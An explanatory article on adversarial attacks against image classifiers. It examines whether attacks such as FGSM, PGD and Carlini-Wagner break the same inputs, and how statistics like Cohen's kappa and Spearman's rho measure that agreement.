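# Do different adversarial attacks succeed on the same inputs, and what does their agreement say about robustness as a metric?

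## What does it mean for attacks to share adversarial examples?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that makes a small change to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the study of these attacks on neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled correctly and made changes that a viewer can hardly see. AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", though they showed unrelated things. Researchers have since written many attacks, which differ in how they search for the change. Different attacks on the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. Some researchers have concluded that robustness is a property of the input itself, and that robust inputs are the typical members of their class. Whether this follows depends on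 exactly what the attacks agree about, and researchers use several of the relevant terms in more than one sense.

### Boundaries, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an input, which in most of this literature is an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network receives the image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three in colour), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal, and crossing it changes the label. A perturbation is a list of numbers added to the pixel values, and an attack succeeds when the perturbed image lies across the boundary from the original.

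Suppose an image has four grey pixels in a square, with values of 0.6 and 0.6 in the left column and 0.4 and 0.5 in the right. A classifier subtracts the sum of the right column from the sum of the left, and answers "A" if the result is positive and "B" if it is negative. For this image the result is 0.3, so the answer is A. Darkening both left pixels by 0.08 and brightening both right pixels by 0.08 lowers the result by 0.32, to −0.02, which changes the answer to B.

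A norm measures the size of such a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.08. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, here 0.16. Darkening only one left pixel, by 0.31, would also flip the answer, and that change has size 0.31 in both norms. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change an attack may make in a stated norm. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attack could make the four-pixel change but not the one-pixel change.

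The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. For the four-pixel image, it is just over 0.075 in L-infinity and 0.15 in L2. An image whose columns differed by 0.8 would have distances of 0.2 and 0.4. The source input is the unmodified input from which an attack starts, a term adapted from "source images" in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). A source input is fragile if its adversarial distance is small and robust if it is large.

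Distances are far smaller for real photographs than for this toy, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds up the products, then shifting every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of pixel values, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. The toy has only four values, while a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528.

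Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Work on agreement between attacks needs a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong even though the change should not matter. The norm used to measure the change is only a proxy for whether it matters. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and acknowledged that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

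### What an attack returns

Some attacks fix a budget and look for a mistake inside it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It starts from the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it does more harm. It then moves every pixel by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

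x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where y is the correct label. On the four-pixel image a budget of 0.1 takes the result from 0.3 to −0.1, a success, and a budget of 0.05 takes it to 0.1, a failure. For a linear classifier like this one no attack within the budget can do better. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and one long step may miss an adversarial example that a more careful search would find.

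Projected gradient descent (PGD) is that more careful search. In the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, it starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the sign direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Careful users also rerun it from other random starts. For a given source input and budget, FGSM and PGD each either succeed or fail. Both search for a high loss without minimizing the perturbation, so the size of a successful perturbation reveals little about the adversarial distance except that it is at most ε.

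The attack of Carlini and Wagner has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 version the user picks a wrong class t, and the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

over perturbations δ. The term f is the amount by which the best-scoring other class still beats t, so it reaches zero once t draws level. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If it is too low, the perturbation shrinks away and the answer never changes; if it is too high, the search rushes across the boundary and wastes distance. The attack therefore tries about twenty values of c by binary search, runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, and keeps the nearest success. To drop the choice of t, one can run it against every wrong class and take the closest result. What comes back for each source input is a distance. A further setting, kappa, makes the attack continue past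 the boundary until the model is confidently wrong. Ozbulak and colleagues set it to 20 in a study of transfer between models, and distances obtained in this way overstate how far off the boundary is.

Each kind of output can be converted into the other. A distance becomes a success or a failure when compared with a budget in the same norm, and running FGSM or PGD at different budgets gives a distance, the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the corresponding measures for a whole model: the average worst-case loss within a budget, and the average or median smallest distance to an adversarial example. In practice, neither can be computed exactly. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, equal to the size of the perturbation it found. An attack can fail even when adversarial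 examples exist nearby, for example because the model's gradients mislead the search (gradient masking), so a failure proves nothing about the distance.

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, also relies on attacks. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues set out to minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget, and used PGD to search for that highest loss. Their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, so an input's adversarial distance depends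 on the model.

### Three things called "shared"

Agreement between attacks depends on their overlap, meaning the source inputs on which both succeed, whether or not they produce the same perturbed image. When Szegedy and colleagues wrote that neural networks share adversarial examples, they were describing transfer, in which an image built to fool one network often fools another. Another kind of sharing is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any image.

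| | Source inputs | Models | Attacks | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | one at a time | one | two or more | may differ between attacks |
| Transfer | one at a time | two or more | one | the same for all the models |
| Universal perturbation | many | one | one | the same for all the inputs |

The wording in published papers blurs these distinctions. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains "universal" as transferability across images rather than models. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because they also work, to a degree, on other networks.

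The four-pixel classifier shows that overlap implies neither transfer nor universality. FGSM and PGD both succeed on the image above with a budget of 0.08, and both do it by darkening the left column and brightening the right. The perturbed image does not fool a second classifier that compares the top row with the bottom row. Each row has lost 0.08 on the left and gained 0.08 on the right, so the second classifier computes the same result as before. Both attacks also succeed on another image, which the original classifier labels B by a small margin, by brightening the left column and darkening the right. The attacks overlap completely on the two images, yet no single perturbation flips both, because the original classifier's result must fall to flip the first and rise to flip the second. Transfer does not imply universality either, since a perturbation that flips the first image may fool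 many similar classifiers but will not flip the second image.

Adversarial examples have transferred between networks even when different attacks succeeded on few of the same images. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, and showed that examples made on an unprotected network transferred well to a distilled one. The older and newer attacks could both have succeeded on at most about one image in 200.

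Universal perturbations only partly transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one for the network GoogLeNet that changed its label on 78.9% of the validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The same perturbation changed the label given by another network, VGG-16, on 39.2% of those images. A high success rate for one perturbation also doesn't predict how a second attack will do, since a gradient-based attack may fail on all the same images if the model masks its gradients.

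Ordinary transfer was already uneven in the early MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. Adversarial examples made for a small two-layer network fooled that network every time, but they fooled a larger network of the same design only 6.6% of the time and a network built on an autoencoder 2% of the time. Examples made for a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled the other models between 34% and 76% of the time, but these examples needed more than twice the distortion.

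Overlap concerns source inputs, each of which can have many adversarial examples. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points around the same image, it reached nearly equal losses, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. Two attacks may therefore succeed on exactly the same inputs without ever producing the same adversarial example.

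### Hard to attack, hard to classify

The word "hard" is more confusing than "shared", because papers use it for opposite ends of the same scale. For Ozbulak and colleagues, a hard image is one that an attacker struggles to turn into an adversarial example. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) had already used the word this way, describing the handwritten digits 0, 2 and 8 as hard to start an attack from and 1, 7 and 9 as easy. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), hard instances are those whose loss under attack stays high throughout training, and some of them are ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts examples near the decision boundary as hard. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls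 images that resist perturbation "easy", though Ozbulak and colleagues would call them hard.

Swapping the labels does not fix this, because how hard an input is to classify and how hard it is to attack are separate quantities. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared the two on MNIST and found that models classify the digit 1 with very high confidence although its adversarial distance is low, so a 1 is easy both to classify and to attack. "Fragile" and "robust" avoid the confusion, while "hard" is clear only when written as "hard to attack" or "hard to classify".

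### From agreement to typicality

Overlap matters because of the following argument: attacks agree about which inputs are fragile, so robustness is a property of the input rather than an artefact of the attack, and the robust inputs are therefore the prototypical ones, meaning those that represent their class well.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measure an input's robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. They report that different attacks put inputs in almost the same order, as measured by rank correlation, and that the same inputs come out as attackable under any attack once the thresholds are adjusted. Liu and colleagues treat difficulty as an intrinsic property of an input, but only given the attack. The model needs the same qualification, because when every attack is run against one model, their agreement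 fits equally well with robustness belonging to the input alone or to the pair of input and model.

The last step comes from Stock and Cisse (2017). Their paper *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* proposed as prototypes the images that a network still classifies correctly after a set number of attack steps. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot turned the idea into a score, ranking images by adversarial distance as one of five measures of how well an example represents its dataset. Stock and Cisse justified their choice of prototypes by saying that these images represent what the classifier has learned about the class. This is a weaker claim than saying that they represent the class itself, and the fragile but confidently classified 1s of MNIST suggest that the two can differ.

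## How should overlap between two attacks be measured?

The argument from agreement to typicality starts with a measurement of how often two attacks succeed on the same source inputs. The obvious measure is a percentage, which is often high but hard to interpret, because two attacks that each succeed on most inputs must overlap heavily even if they have nothing else in common.

### What the success rates already settle

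Suppose attack A succeeds on a share a of the inputs and attack B on a share b. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller share. It also has a floor, because both sets of successes must fit inside the same collection of inputs: if A succeeds on 70% and B on 60%, at least 30% must belong to both. When a and b add up to less than 1, the two sets can avoid each other entirely and the floor is zero. In general,

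max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b)

If the attacks are independent, so that A's success on an input leaves B's chances there unchanged, the expected overlap is a·b.

Take 1,000 inputs, of which A breaks 900 (that is, succeeds on them), B breaks 800, and both break 760.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

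Suppose attack A succeeds on 900 of 1,000 inputs, attack B on 800, and both on 760. A then shares 95% of B's successes, but this figure could not have been lower than 87.5%, because the attacks had to overlap on at least 700 inputs. If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be 720 inputs, or 90% of B's successes. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since the same 760 inputs make up only 84% of A's successes.

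The Jaccard index avoids that choice. It divides the overlap by the number of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds, here 760/940, or 0.81. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. It doesn't correct for chance, so independent attacks with these success rates would still score about 0.73.

The failures are more informative in this example. A fails on 100 inputs, and B also fails on 60 of those, compared with the 20 expected if the attacks were independent. Those 60 inputs also determine the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after every attack, which is 6% here. The excess is too large to be sampling noise. With these totals, chance would rarely move the number of inputs on which both attacks succeed more than about 8 away from the expected 720, and the observed number is 40 above it. The attacks agree more than chance would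 produce, but by much less than "95% shared" suggests.

As success rates approach 100%, two attacks have less room to disagree. If each attack breaks 990 of the 1,000 inputs, the overlap must lie between 980 and 990, so even two attacks that never fail on the same input would share 99% of their successes. If one attack breaks every input, the overlap is the other attack's set of successes. To learn about agreement, a researcher therefore needs a perturbation budget at which both attacks fail reasonably often, or a measure that does not depend on one budget.

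### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two sets of yes-or-no results with the agreement that their success rates alone would produce. Raw agreement counts the inputs on which both attacks succeed or both fail, so in the example it is 760 + 60 out of 1,000, or 82%. Independent attacks would both succeed on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of inputs and both fail on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which makes 74%. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess there could be:

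κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and attacks that agree less often than chance get a negative value.

The same raw agreement can go with very different values of kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Nearly all of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. In a simulated version with the same 88% agreement, split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa was 0.77. Kappa can also be higher where raw agreement is lower. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automated judges of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The judges agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another,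 with a kappa of 0.42.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the same correction to classifiers' errors and called the result error consistency. They showed people and neural networks the same images, marked each answer right or wrong, and tested whether two observers erred on the same images more often than their accuracies implied. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and the network ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The calculation is the same as the one above, with "right" and "wrong" in place of "attack failed" and "attack succeeded". Geirhos et al. treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two observers use the same strategy. Similarly, a kappa of 1 would show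 that two attacks succeed on the same inputs, but not that they search in the same way.

Kappa still depends partly on the attacks' success rates, a weakness that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) worked out for classifiers. When these rates differ, kappa cannot reach 1. In the worked example, the largest possible overlap, 800, would give a kappa of only 0.62, so the observed 0.31 is half the maximum. A weak attack compared with a strong one will score low even if the strong attack breaks every input that the weak one does.

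Kappa is also harder to interpret when the rates are unequal. Klein and colleagues proved that when the rates are equal, kappa is the share of one set of results that would have to be copied from the other if the rest were drawn independently at random. When the rates are unequal, that share depends on which set is copied. By their formula, the 0.31 in the example corresponds to copying 44% of B's results from A, or 25% of A's results from B.

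Kappa is uninformative at extreme success rates. If one attack succeeds on every input, kappa is 0 whatever the other attack's results, unless the other also succeeds on every input, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is also very unstable when both attacks succeed on almost every input. If each fails on 10 inputs out of 1,000, kappa is about −0.01 when they share none of those failures, 0.5 when they share five and 1 when they share all ten, so each shared failure raises it by about a tenth.

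Sampling error matters even at moderate success rates. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the tested inputs, with repeats allowed, and recomputing kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the range to report. For the worked example, that range is roughly 0.23 to 0.38. With 100 inputs in the same proportions, it would be about 0.07 to 0.54, which is wide enough to include both almost no agreement and a good deal of it. When Klein and colleagues applied their method to published comparisons of vision models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

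### Ranking the distances

Kappa measures agreement at one budget and can change when the budget does. Suppose two attacks each search for the smallest successful perturbation for each of five images. The table gives the L-infinity sizes they find, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Image | Smallest perturbation found by A | Smallest perturbation found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
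| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |

B is the weaker attack because it needs a larger perturbation for every image, but the two attacks rank the images in nearly the same order. When both have the same budget, kappa is 0, 0.55, 0.29, 0.29 and 0 at budgets of 1 through 5. When A has a budget of 3 and B has a budget of 5, both break images 1, 2 and 3, and kappa is 1. The low values at equal budgets are due far more to B's weakness than to differences in which images are fragile under each attack.

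A rank correlation compares the two orders directly. Spearman's rho replaces each distance with its rank, from the smallest to the largest, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Here only images 2 and 3 trade places, each moving by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

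Kendall's tau is based on pairs of inputs instead. It is the number of pairs that both attacks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five images make ten pairs, nine of them in the same order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Without ties, the chance that two attacks agree on which of two randomly chosen inputs is more fragile is (1 + τ)/2, here 90%. Rho and tau have different scales, so a rho from one experiment is not comparable with a tau from another.

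Ranks carry more information than success at one budget because they keep the differences among the inputs an attack breaks and among those it doesn't. At a budget of 3, images 1 and 3 both count as broken by attack A, though one has three times the distance of the other. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes how splitting a normally distributed measurement in two at its mean weakens its correlation with other variables, and how splitting it further from the mean weakens the correlation more. A budget that breaks nearly every input splits the distances far from their mean. Ranks also have no units, so they allow comparisons between an attack that minimises L2 size and one that minimises L-infinity size. Raina and Gales used Spearman's rho in this way.

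A rank correlation, however, ignores the sizes of the perturbations. If B needed ten times A's perturbation on every image, rho would still be 1. Rho also gives every part of the order equal weight, so it can be high over a whole test set even when the two attacks differ on which inputs are the most robust. The argument about typicality depends on those inputs.

Attacks produce many ties, which complicate both coefficients. An attack that tries budgets of 2, 4 and 8 can return only those three values, and researchers may assign one maximum value to every input on which an attack never succeeds. Ties make the short formula for rho wrong, so researchers usually give tied inputs their average rank and compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's original tau cannot reach 1 when there are ties, even for a list compared with itself, but a corrected version called tau-b adjusts for them.

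When one attack returns distances and a second returns only success or failure, their rank correlation can't reach 1, and no correction for ties changes that. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* points out that even two identical variables stop correlating perfectly once one has only two values and the other has several. With average ranks, the highest possible rho is about 0.87 if the second attack breaks half the inputs, and about 0.52 if it breaks 90%.

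A narrow spread of distances also lowers rank correlations. The same effect occurs with medical instruments. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a low correlation between a prototype blood-oxygen sensor and a reference device in healthy young adults, whose readings after activity were all between 96% and 99%. With so little variation between people, the correlation can fall towards zero even when the devices agree closely.

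The ordinary correlation between two attacks depends on how much the true adversarial distances vary across inputs, even when the attacks' accuracy stays the same. Suppose each attack overshoots the true distance by a random amount, independently of the other. If the standard deviation of the true distances is twice that of the overshoots, the correlation is 0.8. It falls to 0.5 if the two standard deviations are equal, and to 0.2 if the distances vary half as much as the overshoots.

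A wide spread of adversarial distances can instead inflate the correlation. MNIST contains many 1s with small distances alongside digits with larger ones. Two attacks that both find smaller distances for the 1s than for the other digits would have a fairly high rho on the whole dataset, even if they ranked the images within each digit quite differently. Computing the correlation within each class would reveal this disagreement.

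### Inputs the model already gets wrong

The model misclassifies some inputs before any attack. Robust accuracy correctly counts these as errors, but they distort measures of agreement between attacks, because every attack counts as succeeding on them and their adversarial distance enters the ranking as zero.

Counting misclassified inputs as broken by both attacks can greatly increase the measured overlap. Suppose two attacks are independent on 800 correctly classified inputs, with each breaking 400 and both breaking 200. Half of each attack's successes are shared, raw agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0. If 200 misclassified inputs are added and counted as broken by both, each attack has 600 successes, 400 of them shared. The shared portion rises to 67%, raw agreement to 60%, and kappa to 0.17.

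Rank correlations are distorted more. If the two attacks rank the 800 inputs in unrelated orders, rho is about 0 for those inputs. Adding the 200 zeros, which come from the model's ordinary mistakes, to both lists raises it to about 0.48.

Researchers should therefore report agreement on correctly classified inputs alone, alongside any figure for the full test set. When comparing two models, they should use only the inputs that both classify correctly.

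### A reported overlap of 65%

In *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2021) proposed a training method that assigns each class a target point in the model's output space and keeps the targets far apart. On CIFAR-10, over 65% of the misclassified adversarial examples were common to a network trained this way and an adversarially trained one. They took this as a sign that some samples may be more sensitive to perturbations than others. Their figure compares two models, but overlap between two attacks can be calculated the same way.

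The 65% has no stated denominator. It could be a share of either model's errors, or of all the inputs that at least one model got wrong. The attack is also unstated, and the paper reports two kinds of test: a white-box test, in which PGD attacked each model directly, and a transfer test, in which both models received adversarial examples made on a third network. Robust accuracy was 51.3% for the new method and 56.1% for adversarial training in the white-box test, and 72.5% and 75.1% in the transfer test. These rates are enough to work out what 65% would mean under each reading.

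| What 65% is a share of | White-box: by chance | White-box: kappa | Transfer: by chance | Transfer: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the adversarially trained model | 49% | 0.29 | 28% | 0.48 |
| Errors of the repulsive-prototype model | 44% | 0.41 | 25% | 0.57 |
| Inputs that at least one model got wrong | 30% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.71 |

The overlap exceeds chance under every reading, so the two models tend to fail on the same images, but kappa could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. The two tests would also support different conclusions. The white-box test uses perturbations made separately for each model, so shared errors suggest that the same inputs are fragile for both. The transfer test uses the same altered images for both models, so a shared error may only mean that one particular perturbation transferred to both.

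Ordinary mistakes could account for part of the overlap. On unmodified images, the new method was 92.0% accurate and adversarial training 86.1%, so both models may have misclassified up to 8% of the test images before any attack. If those images stayed misclassified, they would make up as much as 18% of the adversarially trained model's errors in the white-box test and 32% in the transfer test. Checking this would require the name of the attack and, among images that both models classify correctly when unmodified, the number that both models get wrong under attack, the number that only the new method gets wrong, the number that only the adversarially trained model gets wrong, and the number that neither gets wrong.

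Serban and colleagues also compared the mistakes by class. For 60% of the classes, both models had the same most common wrong label. This is weaker evidence about individual inputs, because two models can both misclassify planes as ships without misclassifying the same planes.

Their results also include a case of forced overlap. A network with ordinary training had 93.7% accuracy on unmodified images and 0% under PGD, so it also got wrong every image that the repulsive-prototype model got wrong under attack. The shared portion is 100%, far above 65%, but kappa is 0.

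## Do different attacks succeed on the same inputs?

For image classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from Raina and Gales, who compared how different attacks on the same model ranked the same images. They found strong agreement, but only among gradient-based attacks on undefended networks. There is less evidence on other attacks and models, and it is more mixed.

### Six attacks on undefended networks

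Raina and Gales attacked three networks of different designs (VGG-19, ResNeXt and DenseNet), none of them adversarially trained. They used images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in a hundred classes. For each of 10,000 images per dataset, they recorded the smallest perturbation with which an attack changed the network's answer.

They compared five attacks with FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random starting point. They ran PGD for eight steps. L-BFGS, named after the optimisation algorithm it uses, and Carlini–Wagner both search directly for the smallest perturbation. JSMA, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most affect the class scores. The table gives Spearman's rho between each attack and FGSM on CIFAR-10.

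| Attack compared with FGSM | VGG-19 | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.951 |
| BIM | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.869 | 0.820 | 0.945 |
| L-BFGS | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.938 |
| JSMA | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.901 |

On CIFAR-100 the first four attacks all scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and JSMA scored 0.90 on ResNeXt and 0.91 on DenseNet.

The lowest agreement is between FGSM and Carlini–Wagner on ResNeXt, but no attack scores lowest on every network. On VGG-19, JSMA and PGD have the lowest scores, although PGD works much more like FGSM than Carlini–Wagner does. The choice of network affects agreement more than the choice of attack. On any one network, the five scores differ by at most 0.05, while the Carlini–Wagner score is 0.125 higher on DenseNet than on ResNeXt.

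Even with correlations this high, two attacks can disagree about individual images. If the distances followed a two-dimensional bell curve, two attacks with a rho of 0.82 would agree 81% of the time on which of two random images is more fragile. About 68% of the images in one attack's most robust fifth would also be in the other's. At a rho of 0.95, those figures would be 90% and 83%. By chance, they would be 50% and 20%.

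Raina and Gales define distance by any change in the network's answer, so images that the network already misclassifies do not distort the correlations by entering both lists as zeros. However, they pool all the classes, which can inflate a correlation if some classes are more fragile than others.

### Attackable and robust images

Raina and Gales call an image attackable for a model if its smallest successful perturbation is below a strict threshold, and robust if that perturbation is above a second, much higher threshold. They use two thresholds because there is no single perturbation size at which people start to notice a change. Images that fall between the thresholds are in neither group. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable for every model in a given set, and universally robust if it is robust for every model in the set. Adding a model to the set can shrink these universal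 groups but never enlarge them.

The thresholds for FGSM were 0.05 and 0.39. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.39 is about 99 of the 255 brightness levels, which anyone would see. The thresholds for PGD were lower, at 0.03 and 0.10. PGD is the stronger attack and succeeds with smaller perturbations, so the FGSM thresholds would have put more images in the attackable group and fewer in the robust one. Two attacks can therefore rank images the same way and still need different thresholds.

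The lower threshold fell by 40% and the upper one by 74%, so the change was not a simple rescaling. Raina and Gales conclude that new thresholds pick out the same images, but strictly that would require a perfect correlation. With a rho of 0.84, and again assuming a bell curve, about three in ten of the images in one attack's most robust fifth would fall outside the other attack's most robust fifth.

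### Predicting distances under another attack

Raina and Gales also tried to identify attackable and robust images without attacking them. For each of the three networks, they trained a small classifier to predict the probability that an image was attackable for that network from the network's internal encoding of the image. They averaged the three probabilities and raised the result to a power of at least 1, because fewer images are attackable for every network as more networks are included. They trained a second group of classifiers to find robust images. All the training distances came from FGSM.

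They then tested this detector on new images and a fourth network, a Wide ResNet, first with FGSM distances and then with PGD distances. For comparison, they ranked images by confidence, the probability that a network gives to its own answer. They did this once with the fourth network's confidence and once with the average confidence of the three known networks.

Their measure of success was the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged images that really belong to the group, recall is the share of the group that the detector flags, and

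F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on prevalence, the share p of all images that belong to the group. A detector that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.67 if half the images belong to the group and 0.02 if one in a hundred does. Raina and Gales chose the best cut-off for each method, and flagging every image was always an option, so no method could score below this value. The lowest F1 in each comparison therefore gives an upper bound on prevalence, F1/(2 − F1), shown in the last column of the table. The scores are for images attackable or robust for all four networks.

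| Distances from | Group | Dataset | Detector | Confidence, three known networks | Confidence, fourth network | Prevalence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.660 | 47% |
| FGSM | Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.792 | 66% |
| FGSM | Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 1.5% |
| FGSM | Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.565 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.3% |
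| PGD | Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 0.636 | 47% |
| PGD | Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.846 | 73% |
| PGD | Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| PGD | Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.233 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.3% |

The high scores for attackable images are less impressive than they look. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.893, but a detector that flagged every image could have scored as high as 0.846. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.682 to 0.777, but the thresholds changed as well, so the rise doesn't mean that the detector predicted PGD distances better than the FGSM distances it was trained on.

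The detector's F1 score of 0.048 for robust images under PGD is low partly because at most about 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were robust for all four networks, which made them very hard to find. The score is six times that of either confidence method, but it is still too low to be of much practical use, since it means that precision or recall is below 5%. The detector also did worse than a simpler method on the broader task of finding CIFAR-10 images that were robust for the fourth network, regardless of the other three. Under PGD, the average confidence of the three known networks scored 0.291 on this task, and the detector scored 0.146.

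These results only indirectly support the claim that attacks agree, because the test changed the images, the network and the attack at the same time. If the images fragile under FGSM were unrelated to those fragile under PGD, a detector trained on FGSM distances should have had no advantage under PGD. It did have an advantage, but its lead over the better confidence method was small for attackable images.

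Raina and Gales also used the detector to reduce the number of adversarial examples needed for adversarial training. They trained the Wide ResNet further on adversarial examples made from only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 validation images, chosen at random, by the network's uncertainty, or by the detector's score, which was computed without access to the Wide ResNet. At every fraction, PGD fooled the network least often when the detector had chosen the images, and attacking 40% of the images was enough for competitive gains. The detector's ranking is therefore useful for choosing training images, at least for this network and for PGD with a budget of 0.03.

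### FGSM as the only reference

Every correlation that Raina and Gales report has FGSM on one side. They do not compare PGD with Carlini–Wagner, for instance, and the agreement of each with FGSM settles less than one might expect. If attacks B and C have Spearman correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with attack A, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

On ResNeXt and CIFAR-10, PGD and Carlini–Wagner have correlations of 0.849 and 0.820 with FGSM, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.39 to nearly 1. On DenseNet, it must be at least 0.80.

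The true value is probably well above 0.39. FGSM takes a single step and is the crudest of the six attacks, so its errors may cause much of the disagreement. If each attack overestimates the true distance independently of the others, the correlation between PGD and Carlini–Wagner on ResNeXt should be at least about 0.70, the product of their correlations with FGSM. This would be easy to check, since Raina and Gales needed both sets of distances for their other comparisons.

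### Attacks that do not use gradients

All six attacks rely on derivatives of the model, so misleading gradients could make them all fail on the same images. Adding a decision-based attack, which uses only the label that the model returns, would better test whether fragility is a property of the input. The best known is the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often one far from the original, and takes random steps towards the original while keeping the image misclassified.

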